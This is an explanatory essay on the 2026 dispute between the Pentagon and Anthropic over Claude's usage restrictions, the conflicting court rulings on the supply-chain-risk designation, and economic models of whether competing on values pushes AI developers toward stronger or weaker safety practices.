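Governments can also apply their own values when buying AI. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memorandum on AI with a section headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". The memorandum required every Pentagon contract for AI services to allow "any lawful use".

By then the Pentagon had been negotiating with Anthropic for months. In autumn 2025 it wanted to put Claude on its internal platform, GenAI.mil, and told the company to drop all its restrictions. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. When Hegseth met the company on 24 February, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave it three days to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If Anthropic refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, a designation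 that lets the government exclude a supplier from defence work because of dangers such as sabotage, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits.

The Pentagon's broadest argument is that the president and the American people should decide how the military fights, "not unelected tech executives", as Hegseth put it. Voters can replace a president, and Congress can change the law if it thinks the military has too much freedom, but neither can replace the managers of a private supplier. If every supplier added its own limits, commanders would also have to remember which tools they could use for which lawful tasks.

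The Pentagon had practical worries as well. Emil Michael, the official who led the negotiations, said Anthropic had told him the military would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. He also said one of its executives had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Anthropic trains the model, so it could build in refusals that soldiers would discover only when they needed help. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to the "operational uncertainty" that arises when a supplier of critical technology keeps control over lawful uses.

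Anthropic argued that it knew better than its customer, the Pentagon, where Claude fails. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. If he is right about the law, "all lawful uses" would include some that legislators never considered. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

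Anthropic also answered the practical worries with evidence that it could not see the military's prompts or alter a model already in use, which the government did not rebut. Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to the operation Michael mentioned. The government later stopped arguing that Anthropic might interfere during an operation and argued instead that the company could tamper with a future version of Claude.

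This evidence makes sabotage look unlikely, but it doesn't settle who should decide. A buyer can trust a supplier and still reject its terms. Judge Rita Lin, who decided the California case, accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

It is also unclear whether the public opposes the Pentagon's position. The Atlantic Council's *The Anthropic standoff reveals a larger crisis of trust over AI* (2026) claims that it does, because 80% of Americans think the government should maintain AI safety rules even if they slow development. But the survey question was about rules made by the government, and someone could support those while opposing limits written by a company.

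### Two designations and two rulings

The government designated Anthropic under two different laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a separate court. It won in California and lost in Washington.

| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
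| What they might do, apart from sabotage | "Otherwise subvert" a system | "Otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026, designation unlawful | 25 September 2026, designation lawful, by 2 votes to 1 |
| Practical result | A permanent injunction against the designation and Trump's order to agencies | The Pentagon can remove Claude and bar contractors from using it in Pentagon work |

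Lin found that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. Michael's four-page memo justifying the designation came one business day after Hegseth announced it. According to the memo, the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Two days after writing it, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and said, "I think we are very close here." Lin also thought that if officials feared sabotage, it made little sense to threaten to use the Defense Production Act, which would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security. She ruled against Anthropic on its claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers.

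The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result under the other law in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that training restrictions into Claude counts as manipulating it, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had "no reason to doubt" the company's "noble intentions", but thought the law depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority also rejected the retaliation claim.

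Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

The two courts in effect disagreed about whether the government had made a values-based choice. In Lin's account, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than comparable models, which left "trust" as its reason for singling out Anthropic. On that account, a company with the same model and contract terms but a friendlier public attitude would probably have escaped punishment. On the Washington majority's reading, that company would have posed the same risk, because the risk came from the restrictions themselves. Hegseth's announcement fits Lin's account better, since in it he attacked Anthropic's "ideology" and promised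 "a better and more patriotic service".

The Washington ruling could affect other developers because they also train their models to refuse some requests. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government could now use the law against any American supplier whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case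 Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear the case because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The strength of that evidence depends on how many similar rulings the court let stand.

### How agencies and contractors reacted

Federal agencies began cutting off Claude within hours of Trump's order on 27 February. The government's personnel office blocked access that day, and the State Department told staff in an internal message to cancel everything with Anthropic "ASAP". The agencies were following the president's order rather than making their own judgments about Anthropic's values.

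Lin suspended the measures on 26 March. In April, NASA and the National Security Agency began using Anthropic's new Mythos model, according to news reports cited in her ruling. The National Security Agency is part of the Defense Department, which was still calling the company a risk.

It is unclear whether the Pentagon formally ended its contracts with Anthropic. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* says the Pentagon cancelled them after the designation. But the government argued in California that it had not yet terminated Anthropic's federal contracts, and Judge Lin said this was because of her injunction.

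Contractors faced a harder decision than the agencies. Hegseth announced that every company doing business with the military must stop all commercial activity with Anthropic, even activity unrelated to defence. Lin ruled that Hegseth had no authority to do this. The surviving designation covers only work for the Pentagon, but a contractor may not know which of its systems use Claude, for example if another supplier's software runs on it. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that federal contractors relying on Anthropic's models face legal risk and disruption.

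Anthropic told the court that more than a hundred business customers had contacted it expressing "deep fear, confusion, and doubt". One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract replaced Claude with a competing model in its non-military work for the Food and Drug Administration.

A government contractor could approve of Anthropic's refusal and still stop using Claude to protect its government work. Suppose the contractor saves $1 million a year by using Claude instead of the next-best model, and makes $40 million a year in profit from government work. If using Claude adds even a 5% chance of losing that work, the expected loss is $2 million, twice the saving.

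### Whether the dispute brought Anthropic business

Anthropic warned the court that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". But its annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $30 billion in April, according to company figures in Quartz's *After the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, the AI startup sued*. The number of customers spending at least $1 million a year had more than doubled since February, to over 1,000.

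The consumer boycott of ChatGPT can't explain most of this growth. At $20 a month, Anthropic would have needed almost 88 million new subscribers to add $21 billion a year in revenue, about two and a half times as many individual subscribers as ChatGPT reportedly had. Quartz attributes the growth mainly to businesses and calls Claude Code a major driver.

Given the timing, the dispute probably doesn't explain most of the business growth either. A large company that heard of Anthropic's refusal in late February would have had about six weeks to review the product, sign a contract and start spending at a rate of $1 million a year. Some could do that, but many of the new million-dollar customers were probably already using Claude and spent more as their programmers relied on it more. Businesses often pay by usage, so their spending can rise without a new decision about the supplier.

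The dispute could still have helped Anthropic in smaller ways. The publicity may have put Claude on some buyers' shortlists. Anthropic also kept to its stated terms under heavy pressure, which a cautious buyer might take as evidence that the company would keep its promises about customers' data.

The dispute could have hurt Anthropic even though the company grew. When the government cited Anthropic's rising valuation in court to argue otherwise, Lin replied that her injunction had held off the damage. Demand for coding tools could also have hidden a loss of customers among contractors.

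Anthropic's sales records could separate some of these effects. If its stance won business, companies that use Claude for work other than programming should have sharply increased their spending after 27 February, by more than rival developers' customers did. If the designation lost it business, spending by companies with Pentagon contracts should have grown more slowly than spending by similar companies without them. Sales teams often record why a customer chose or rejected a product, but buyers may mention ethics to a salesperson even when it didn't decide the contract.

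## Whether competing on values raises or lowers safety standards

When a developer wins customers by being careful, standards across the industry rise only if its rivals respond by becoming more careful too. They might become less careful instead. People in the industry call these outcomes a race to the top and a race to the bottom. Both could happen at once if developers improve the safety work that customers notice and neglect the work that customers never hear about.

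### Why developers might cut corners

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) explains how competition could lead AI companies to spend too little on safety. All three authors were affiliated with OpenAI at the time.

Competition may lower safety standards by putting careful developers at a disadvantage. A careful developer pays for testing and research, may have to limit what its product can do, and turns down some profitable products. It also takes longer to release its products, while a company that releases first can win customers who then find it troublesome to switch, and can get scarce data, hardware and researchers before its rivals.

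Customers could make up for the costs of safety work by paying more for safer products, but they can't see most of that work. They also have little reason to pay for protecting strangers, just as a car buyer may not think about the pedestrians a brake fault would endanger. If no rule binds every company, a careful developer can't count on its rivals to bear the same costs, so it cuts back to keep up, and its rivals do the same. They all end up in roughly the same competitive positions as before but with riskier products, though each might have preferred that nobody cut back. Economists call this a collective action problem.

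Askell and colleagues point out that being first may not be worth much, because a company that enters later can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. They also ask why drug companies, which gain a lot by reaching the market early, don't race to the bottom. They think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market pressure make unsafe drugs expensive for the companies that sell them, which suggests that a race to the bottom requires weak rules as well as strong competition.

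### The model in *Racing to the Precipice*

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turned the argument into a mathematical model. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

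A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest version, nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. Suppose *n* teams all choose the same safety level and one of them lowers its own by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of letting a rival win is worth *es*. But the team would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier, which costs it ε/*n*. The gain and the loss balance when

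$$s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. The table applies the model's formulas with µ set to 1, so that dropping every precaution helps a team as much as going from the lowest possible capability to the highest.

| Teams | Enmity | Risk if nobody knows any team's capability | Risk if each team knows only its own | Risk if everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
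| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More enmity always increases the risk of disaster. More teams usually do too, except when capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. For example, when µ, the importance of capability relative to risk-taking, is 4 and enmity is 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%.

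Surprisingly, information increases the danger, because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risk, and so does a leader that knows a rival is close behind. When all teams have full information, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity. A lead of 0.2 with an enmity of 1 therefore gives a safety level of 0.2 and an 80% chance of disaster.

This result is about information on capability, such as benchmark scores, and gives no reason to keep safety practices secret. Enmity is more relevant to competition on values. If a developer's managers come to believe their own advertising that their rivals are irresponsible, they will think it more important to win, and in the model this leads them to take more risks. OpenAI made a promise in 2018 that would have the opposite effect. It committed, in a passage Askell and colleagues quote, to "stop competing with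 and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence first.

The model leaves out customers because no team sells anything until one of them wins. Real developers sell subscriptions every month and can lose business over their conduct long before anyone wins. The race may also never end, if developers keep trying to stay ahead of each other.

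In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) simulated such a race with pairs of participants. Players chose repeatedly between Safe, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices also increased the chance that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

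The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was higher, but found no difference between 60% and 90%. They then looked for other patterns and found that, among 338 participants, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just done so. The evidence for the claim in the title is weaker. Players who were behind chose Unsafe more often, but in the full statistical analysis this was significant only when the researchers allowed for each player's first move (p = 0.048, 0.113 otherwise).

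Players also tended to switch to Safe after an opponent played Safe, so copying could raise standards as well as lower them. But nobody in the game rewarded safe play, and the setbacks hurt only the player who took the risks.

### Anthropic's case for a race to the top

Anthropic argues that a careful company can use competition to raise its rivals' safety standards. Anthropic's *Making AI systems you can rely on* lists starting "a race to the top on safety" among the company's values and claims, without offering evidence, that "the market agrees". In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says the company wants to make safety "something on which AI companies compete", though he accepts that commercial incentives can also cause a race to the bottom.

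Amodei describes how this is supposed to work in a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He says other companies can adopt the safety methods Anthropic publishes, and its risk reports help the public supervise the industry. He also says Anthropic's practices attract good researchers, which gives rivals a reason to copy those practices. When candidates join because of some practice X, he asks them to "tell the companies you turned down that you chose Anthropic because of X". He says once a few candidates have done this, the other companies almost always become much more interested in X.

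This is Anthropic's own account, and Amodei doesn't say which companies or practices he means. It is plausible, though, because a job candidate can question a company's staff for hours, and a company notices when it loses a researcher it wanted. A customer knows much less and usually cancels without explaining why. Amodei says only that something similar "sometimes" happens with customers. A race to the top could therefore exist even if people's views when choosing an assistant contribute very little to it.

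Critics accept that customers have some influence. *Don't rely on a race to the top*, a post on the forum LessWrong, grants that when models are unreliable, customers get upset and developers hurry to fix them. Once one finds a solution, its rivals are under pressure to find one too. But this works only for failures that customers notice.

### When customers make safety pay

Suppose a developer spends $60 million a year on testing and security, and each paying customer brings in $120 a year after the cost of serving them. The spending pays for itself if it wins or keeps 500,000 paying customers who would otherwise be with a rival. If 10 million people are choosing between the two companies, that is 5% of them.

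Customers can respond only to what they know about. If a quarter of them hear about the programme, a fifth of those who do must choose the developer because of it. In general, safety pays when

$$\text{Margin} \times \text{Customers} \times \text{Share who notice} \times \text{Share of those who move} > \text{Cost}$$

A fifth is a large share to expect. In the survey of AI enthusiasts described earlier, about a fifth of paying ChatGPT users said they would move to a competitor if the price rose by 25%. Everyone who heard about the developer's care would have to value it roughly as much as avoiding that price rise.

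The share who notice should also exclude people who would have thought well of the developer without the programme. Suppose 25% of customers consider the developer careful when it runs the programme, but advertising alone would have convinced 15%. The programme then changes the opinion of only 10%, or a million people, and half of them would have to switch developers.

Some safety work can't pay for itself by attracting customers. Suppose a developer spends $60 million protecting its models from theft, and only 1% of 10 million customers ever hear how well it does this. Even if all 100,000 of them switched to that developer, they would bring in $12 million, a fifth of the cost. The full 10 million might easily pay for a $60 million improvement to privacy controls, which they can see and which protects them personally. Competition could therefore raise standards for privacy while lowering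 them for security.

Selling to businesses can make the $60 million easier to cover. At the same 50% margin, it would take 67 firms, each paying $30 a month for each of 5,000 employees. Many large firms also check a supplier's security before they buy.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a developer that supplies one AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers' questions. When the model gives bad legal advice or insults someone, the agency's reputation suffers. Both the developer and the agencies can pay for extra safety training.

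Competition leads the agencies to do more safety training than would maximise their joint profit. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes sales from the others, so much of its gain is their loss. With five agencies, moderately similar services and one plausible setting for how quickly training reduces accidents, Tsoy's formulas imply that each agency does 53% more training than the amount that maximises joint profit.

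But more competition doesn't always increase safety. With the same settings, each agency would do about 17% less training if there were five agencies instead of two, because each would be smaller and have less to protect. The developer may also invest too little in safety, because it has to bargain with each agency over fees and collects only part of what its safety work is worth to them. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks, and the main model has only one developer, so it doesn't cover competition between developers.

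The reward for going first can also shrink if rivals copy a successful programme. Suppose a developer gains exactly 500,000 customers from its programme, and its rivals match the programme after six months and win them all back. The developer has earned an extra $30 million and still has to spend $60 million a year. Standards may stay high, since any company that dropped its programme would now lose customers. But a manager who expected to be copied so quickly would have little commercial reason to start. The case for starting is stronger if customers find it hard to switch back, or if the company wants higher standards for their own sake.

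### What developers expect of each other

Customers who care about safety can make it easier for developers to cooperate, even if there are too few of them to make safety profitable by itself. In a hypothetical example, two developers each earn $100 million a year when both are careful and $60 million when neither is. If only one is careful, customers who care about safety shift some profit from the careless developer to the careful one.

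| Profit that customers move | Careful developer, if the other is careless | Careless developer, if the other is careful | Most profitable choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $20 million | $120 million | Be careless, whatever the other does |
| $30 million | $50 million | $90 million | Do what the other does |
| $50 million | $70 million | $70 million | Be careful, whatever the other does |

In the middle row, customers' choices make it better for each developer to be careful, but only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to be careful too.

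Askell and colleagues list five things that help companies cooperate: trust, a larger gain when everyone is careful, a smaller loss from being careful alone, a smaller gain from being careless alone, and a larger loss when nobody is careful. When customers reward care, they directly reduce the loss from being careful alone and the gain from being careless alone.

A company can also limit its losses by making its commitments depend on what its rivals do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal commentary on an earlier version, the policy always said that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers weren't keeping similar ones. Such a clause makes it less risky for a company to commit first. But rivals who expect Anthropic to use the clause have less reason to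 trust the commitment, and customers may not realise that it is conditional.

Agreements could create more trust, but competition law limits what rivals may agree to. Amodei says some ways of coordinating to slow AI development would be "legally challenging" and would need government support.

Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, blames the companies for this situation. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reports his view that they stalled regulation for years, and that there might have been no such race if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. Anthropic says it has long argued for regulation, but Tegmark includes it among the labs that "succumb to the incentives" and calls it the most striking case because it always talked so much about safety. A law would apply to careful and careless developers alike, so the careful ones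 would not have to rely on customers noticing the difference.

### When concerned customers leave

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two ways to respond when an organisation gets worse. Customers can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. Exit usually puts pressure on a company, but it can also remove the people who would have complained most. Hirschman had seen this in Nigeria, where the railways stayed bad despite competition from lorries. The most demanding customers had switched to lorries, and the government covered the railways' losses.

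The same thing could happen when a developer advertises its values. Suppose a rival has 10 million paying customers, a million of whom care about safety. The rival is considering cancelling its $60 million safety programme, but 60% of the customers who care about safety would leave if it did.

| | All the concerned customers are still there | 400,000 have already left |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned customers | 1,000,000 | 600,000 |
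| Number who would leave over the cancellation | 600,000 | 360,000 |
| Margin lost by cancelling | $72 million | $43 million |
| Cost saved by cancelling | $60 million | $60 million |
| Decision | Keep the programme | Cancel it |

The careful developer took 400,000 customers from its rival and made the rival less careful. After the cancellation, the 9.24 million customers who stay with the rival use a less safe product, which could also harm other people. Investors could make matters worse, as Nigeria's government did, by covering losses that would otherwise force the company to change.

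This assumes that people who leave never come back. If at least 140,000 of the 400,000 would return to a rival that kept its programme, the rival would again lose 500,000 customers by cancelling, and keeping the programme would at least break even. Everyone whose choice depends on a company's conduct helps discipline it, including people who currently use something else. This pressure suits the market for AI assistants well, because people can return in minutes and many never fully leave. Most of Claude's new users in the spring of 2026 also kept using ChatGPT, so OpenAI could still lose their business.

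The careful developer also gains customers who would leave if it lowered its standards. This sorting of customers therefore makes one company more careful and the other less so. That may be harmless if one improves about as much as the other worsens and their risks simply add up. It is much worse if the main danger is a single disaster, which is most likely to come from the least careful developer.

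Employees can leave too, and they are harder to replace than customers. A safety researcher who joins Anthropic won't be arguing for caution inside another company. Amodei has asked recruits to tell the companies they turned down why they did so, which adds voice to exit. Customers can do the same by giving a reason when they cancel, but they can't stay to see whether anyone acts on it.

### When a good image costs less than good conduct

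A developer can gain a reputation for safety by advertising instead of improving safety. Suppose a $60 million safety programme and a $15 million advertising campaign would each attract 600,000 customers, worth $72 million in total. The programme would make a profit of $12 million and the campaign $57 million. The more customers care about values, the more it is worth spending on either, but a company interested only in profit would choose the campaign and might cut its safety budget to pay for it.

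A false image is risky, however. If exposure would cost the company $200 million in lost business, the campaign is less profitable than the programme when the chance of exposure is above 22.5%. Advertising its care also gives journalists, regulators and staff a standard to hold the company to. Staff who joined because they believed the adverts may be the first to object when the company falls short.

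Competing on values works well to raise safety standards where failures are easy to discover. Customers will probably find out if a company that advertised privacy sells their conversations, but they may never find out if it skipped a test for dangerous capabilities. Companies are therefore most tempted to advertise instead of doing the safety work that customers can't check. Only outside inspection would make these hidden failures more likely to be exposed.

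### When a rival takes the refused business

OpenAI took over military work within hours of Anthropic losing its contract. Amodei has said that Anthropic also gives up "significant short-term revenue" by restricting sales to companies controlled by China, and that it is the only frontier AI company with such a restriction. If he is right, those companies can still buy from its competitors. Refusing a customer may therefore send it to a less careful supplier and give that supplier money to grow.

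Whether refusing to supply a service does any good depends on whether the buyer would have accepted safeguards. Suppose a use would cause 100 units of harm without safeguards and 50 with them, and that a rival would replace 90% of the refused service without safeguards. If the buyer accepts safeguards, supplying the service leads to 50 units of harm and refusing leads to 90. If the buyer insists on no safeguards, supplying it leads to 100 units and refusing still leads to 90. The Pentagon wouldn't accept Anthropic's last two restrictions, so the second comparison applies to those uses.

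A refusal can also change the terms a rival gets. Sam Altman said that OpenAI's contract has the core limits Anthropic asked for. If that is right, the limits still apply even though another company got the work, and Anthropic's public stand may have made it harder for OpenAI to give them up. A refusal also prevents some of the harm if the rival does less for the customer, charges more or takes months to replace the old system.

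### When a developer races in order to be safe

A developer that thinks it is more careful than its rivals has a reason to try to beat them. It can tell itself, its staff and its customers that everyone is safer if it stays ahead. But it has to build more powerful models quickly to stay ahead, and then its rivals have to hurry as well.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a two-player race. It links what it calls the "Saviour's Trap" to players who invest different amounts in safety research and so face different risks of building an AI they can't control, but its analysis of this link is only preliminary. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a new team with good intentions would usually increase the danger just by joining the race.

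A careful developer's effect on overall safety depends on how much its entry raises its competitors' risk. Suppose two developers have equal chances of winning, and whichever wins has a 10% chance of causing a disaster. A more careful developer then joins, with the same chance of winning as each of the others but only a 4% chance of causing a disaster if it wins. If the others don't change, the overall risk falls to 8%. If the extra competition raises their risk to 13%, the overall risk is back at 10%. If their risk rises above 13%, everyone would have been safer had the careful developer stayed out, even though it kept its own standards.

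Amodei says his strategy is to prove that responsible practices are possible and get the rest of the industry to adopt them, not to rush to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He acknowledges "a real tension" because a leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards, but being ahead also speeds up the whole field. He thinks Anthropic's record, which he says includes giving up revenue and parts of its lead, shows that the strategy is right overall.

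In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial racing can do harm, but points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. This means that Anthropic profits from a strategy whose benefits are hard for outsiders to measure, though it doesn't show that Amodei is insincere.

Amodei's defenders make a serious argument that Anthropic didn't start the race and that the others would still be running it if Anthropic closed. In the example, that makes it more likely that the rivals' risk would have risen anyway. A leading developer can also offer to slow down, which would mean little coming from a company far behind. How strong this argument is depends on whether Anthropic gives up some of its lead when others agree to do the same, or always finds a reason to go faster. A customer who subscribes to Claude to support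 safety is paying for both Anthropic's safety research and its fast AI development.

### When customers want fewer restrictions

Competition on values doesn't necessarily favour caution, because some customers think a company shows good values by trusting adults to decide for themselves. Others just want an assistant that refuses less. The few Grok users in the enthusiast survey gave Grok's content policy as their top reason for using it, and they may include both kinds of customer.

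As more developers advertise their caution, another developer has more reason to do the opposite. Suppose 400,000 customers would choose a developer for being stricter and 600,000 for being looser. If two strict developers already share the first group, a third that joined them would get about 133,000 customers, assuming they split evenly. If it dropped restrictions instead, it would get all 600,000 customers in the second group and save money on safety work.

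Many of the restrictions that annoy people have little to do with serious harm. A developer can let its assistant write violent scenes for novels without letting it help anyone build a weapon. Very few customers want help with weapons, and a developer that gave it would risk losing the business customers who pay most. So developers can compete to be less strict about fiction, jokes and politics while keeping their protections against the gravest misuse. But a developer might also cut its tests for such misuse, since the customers it is trying to attract would see only that the assistant refuses less.

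## What developers did when values became a selling point

Since 2025, the leading developers have weakened some safety promises and made new ones. A weakened promise is evidence of a race to the bottom only if the company was responding to what its rivals did or might do, and a new one is evidence of a race to the top only if a more careful rival was gaining something the company also wanted, such as customers or researchers. Accidents, laws and unhappy employees can lead to the same changes, so the timing of each change and the company's explanation for it matter.

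### Two weaker promises about dangerous models

Since 15 April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has let the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists four conditions. The company would first confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

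The public acknowledgement is the only condition outsiders can easily check, and the others still allow a large drop in safeguards. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99% of attempts to misuse a model, and a rival releases an equally capable model whose safeguards stop 50%. OpenAI could relax its own to 60% and still be more protective than the rival. It could also argue that the overall risk had barely changed, because anyone determined to misuse a model could already use the rival's.

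Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause at the time. OpenAI's stated reason, that other developers might release unsafe systems, fits the race-to-the-bottom argument. But The Decoder points out that the new framework followed reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4, so the company may have wanted more freedom regardless of what its rivals did. The boycott can't have been the cause, because it came ten months later. OpenAI doesn't appear to have announced any adjustment under the clause, so the clause shows only that the company prepared for a race to the bottom.

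Anthropic weakened a more important promise on 24 February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company had originally committed to pause developing and deploying its models if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before they reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy removed that unconditional pledge. Anthropic usually publishes a marked-up copy when it revises the policy, but it lists none for this version, perhaps because it rewrote so much of the text.

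Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). It also told Business Insider that "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation had influenced the decision, Firstpost reports. A company that sells itself on safety has little reason to invent an explanation that makes it look less principled. The blogger Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thinks The Wall Street Journal oversimplified the change by blaming competitive pressure, but he doesn't think that explanation is wrong. He adds that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments.

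Two other possible explanations are pressure from Hegseth and legal risk. Hegseth gave Anthropic his ultimatum on the same day, but he wanted fewer limits on how the military used Claude, and a promise to pause development didn't restrict military use. Legal risk is more plausible. GovAI notes that California, New York and the European Union have all based rules on frameworks like Anthropic's. A company that can be fined for breaking its own framework has a reason to promise less. Anthropic didn't mention this, though, and complained that there was too little regulation.

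Customers did not punish Anthropic for changing its pause pledge. Four days later, Claude reached first place in the App Store because of the company's stand on surveillance and weapons. Most of the people downloading it had probably never heard of the pledge.

### Military contracts

When OpenAI took on the Pentagon work that Anthropic had lost, Altman said he wanted to calm the dispute and that the Pentagon should offer the same terms to every developer. He also said the contract kept Anthropic's two limits, so it's hard to say whether OpenAI lowered its standards to get the work.

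Google had accepted military work long before the dispute. In February 2025 it removed from its AI principles a promise not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance that violates international norms. Its executives wrote that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. All four were pursuing the same large customer at the same time, and none was responding to another's refusal.

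The backlash against OpenAI came quickly, and ChatGPT's uninstalls surged over the weekend. On Monday 2 March, Altman said that OpenAI would add wording to rule out the intentional use of its models for domestic surveillance of Americans. In the same message, he called the original announcement sloppy.

No other change followed a customer revolt so closely, but Altman also faced pressure from employees and the press. He had written the message for OpenAI's staff before making it public. Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees had signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's limits, and press critics were objecting to the contract's wording. ChatGPT's daily users in the United States had fallen only 2% from the week before, which by itself is a weak commercial reason to reopen a military contract. Managers may still have feared that the decline would grow.

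OpenAI published the added wording, so it kept the promise in that sense. Outsiders can't see how the military uses the models, and under a ban on "intentional" surveillance, people could still dispute what officials intended.

### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

On 12 September 2026, Amodei promised to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic with the same access as an employee. Altman made the same promise for OpenAI that day. If the race-to-the-top argument is right, companies should match each other in this way. Both companies have since published enough detail to compare what they did.

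Anthropic named its first partner within a week. Its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Accenture, a consulting company, would evaluate Anthropic's models, and that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. The expected investment is not a binding commitment, and Accenture has a commercial interest in reassuring businesses about AI because it helps them adopt it.

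The nonprofit METR is a more convincing choice. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started work. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic then became more open in negotiations (*Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*).

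OpenAI moved more slowly. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 22 September the company published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors, including time for the company to fix problems before publication. On 16 November, OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its first assessors. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with Apollo's at OpenAI.

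| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people with company hardware and office space | Six people for four months |
| Information they can't see | Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Whatever OpenAI withholds because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property |
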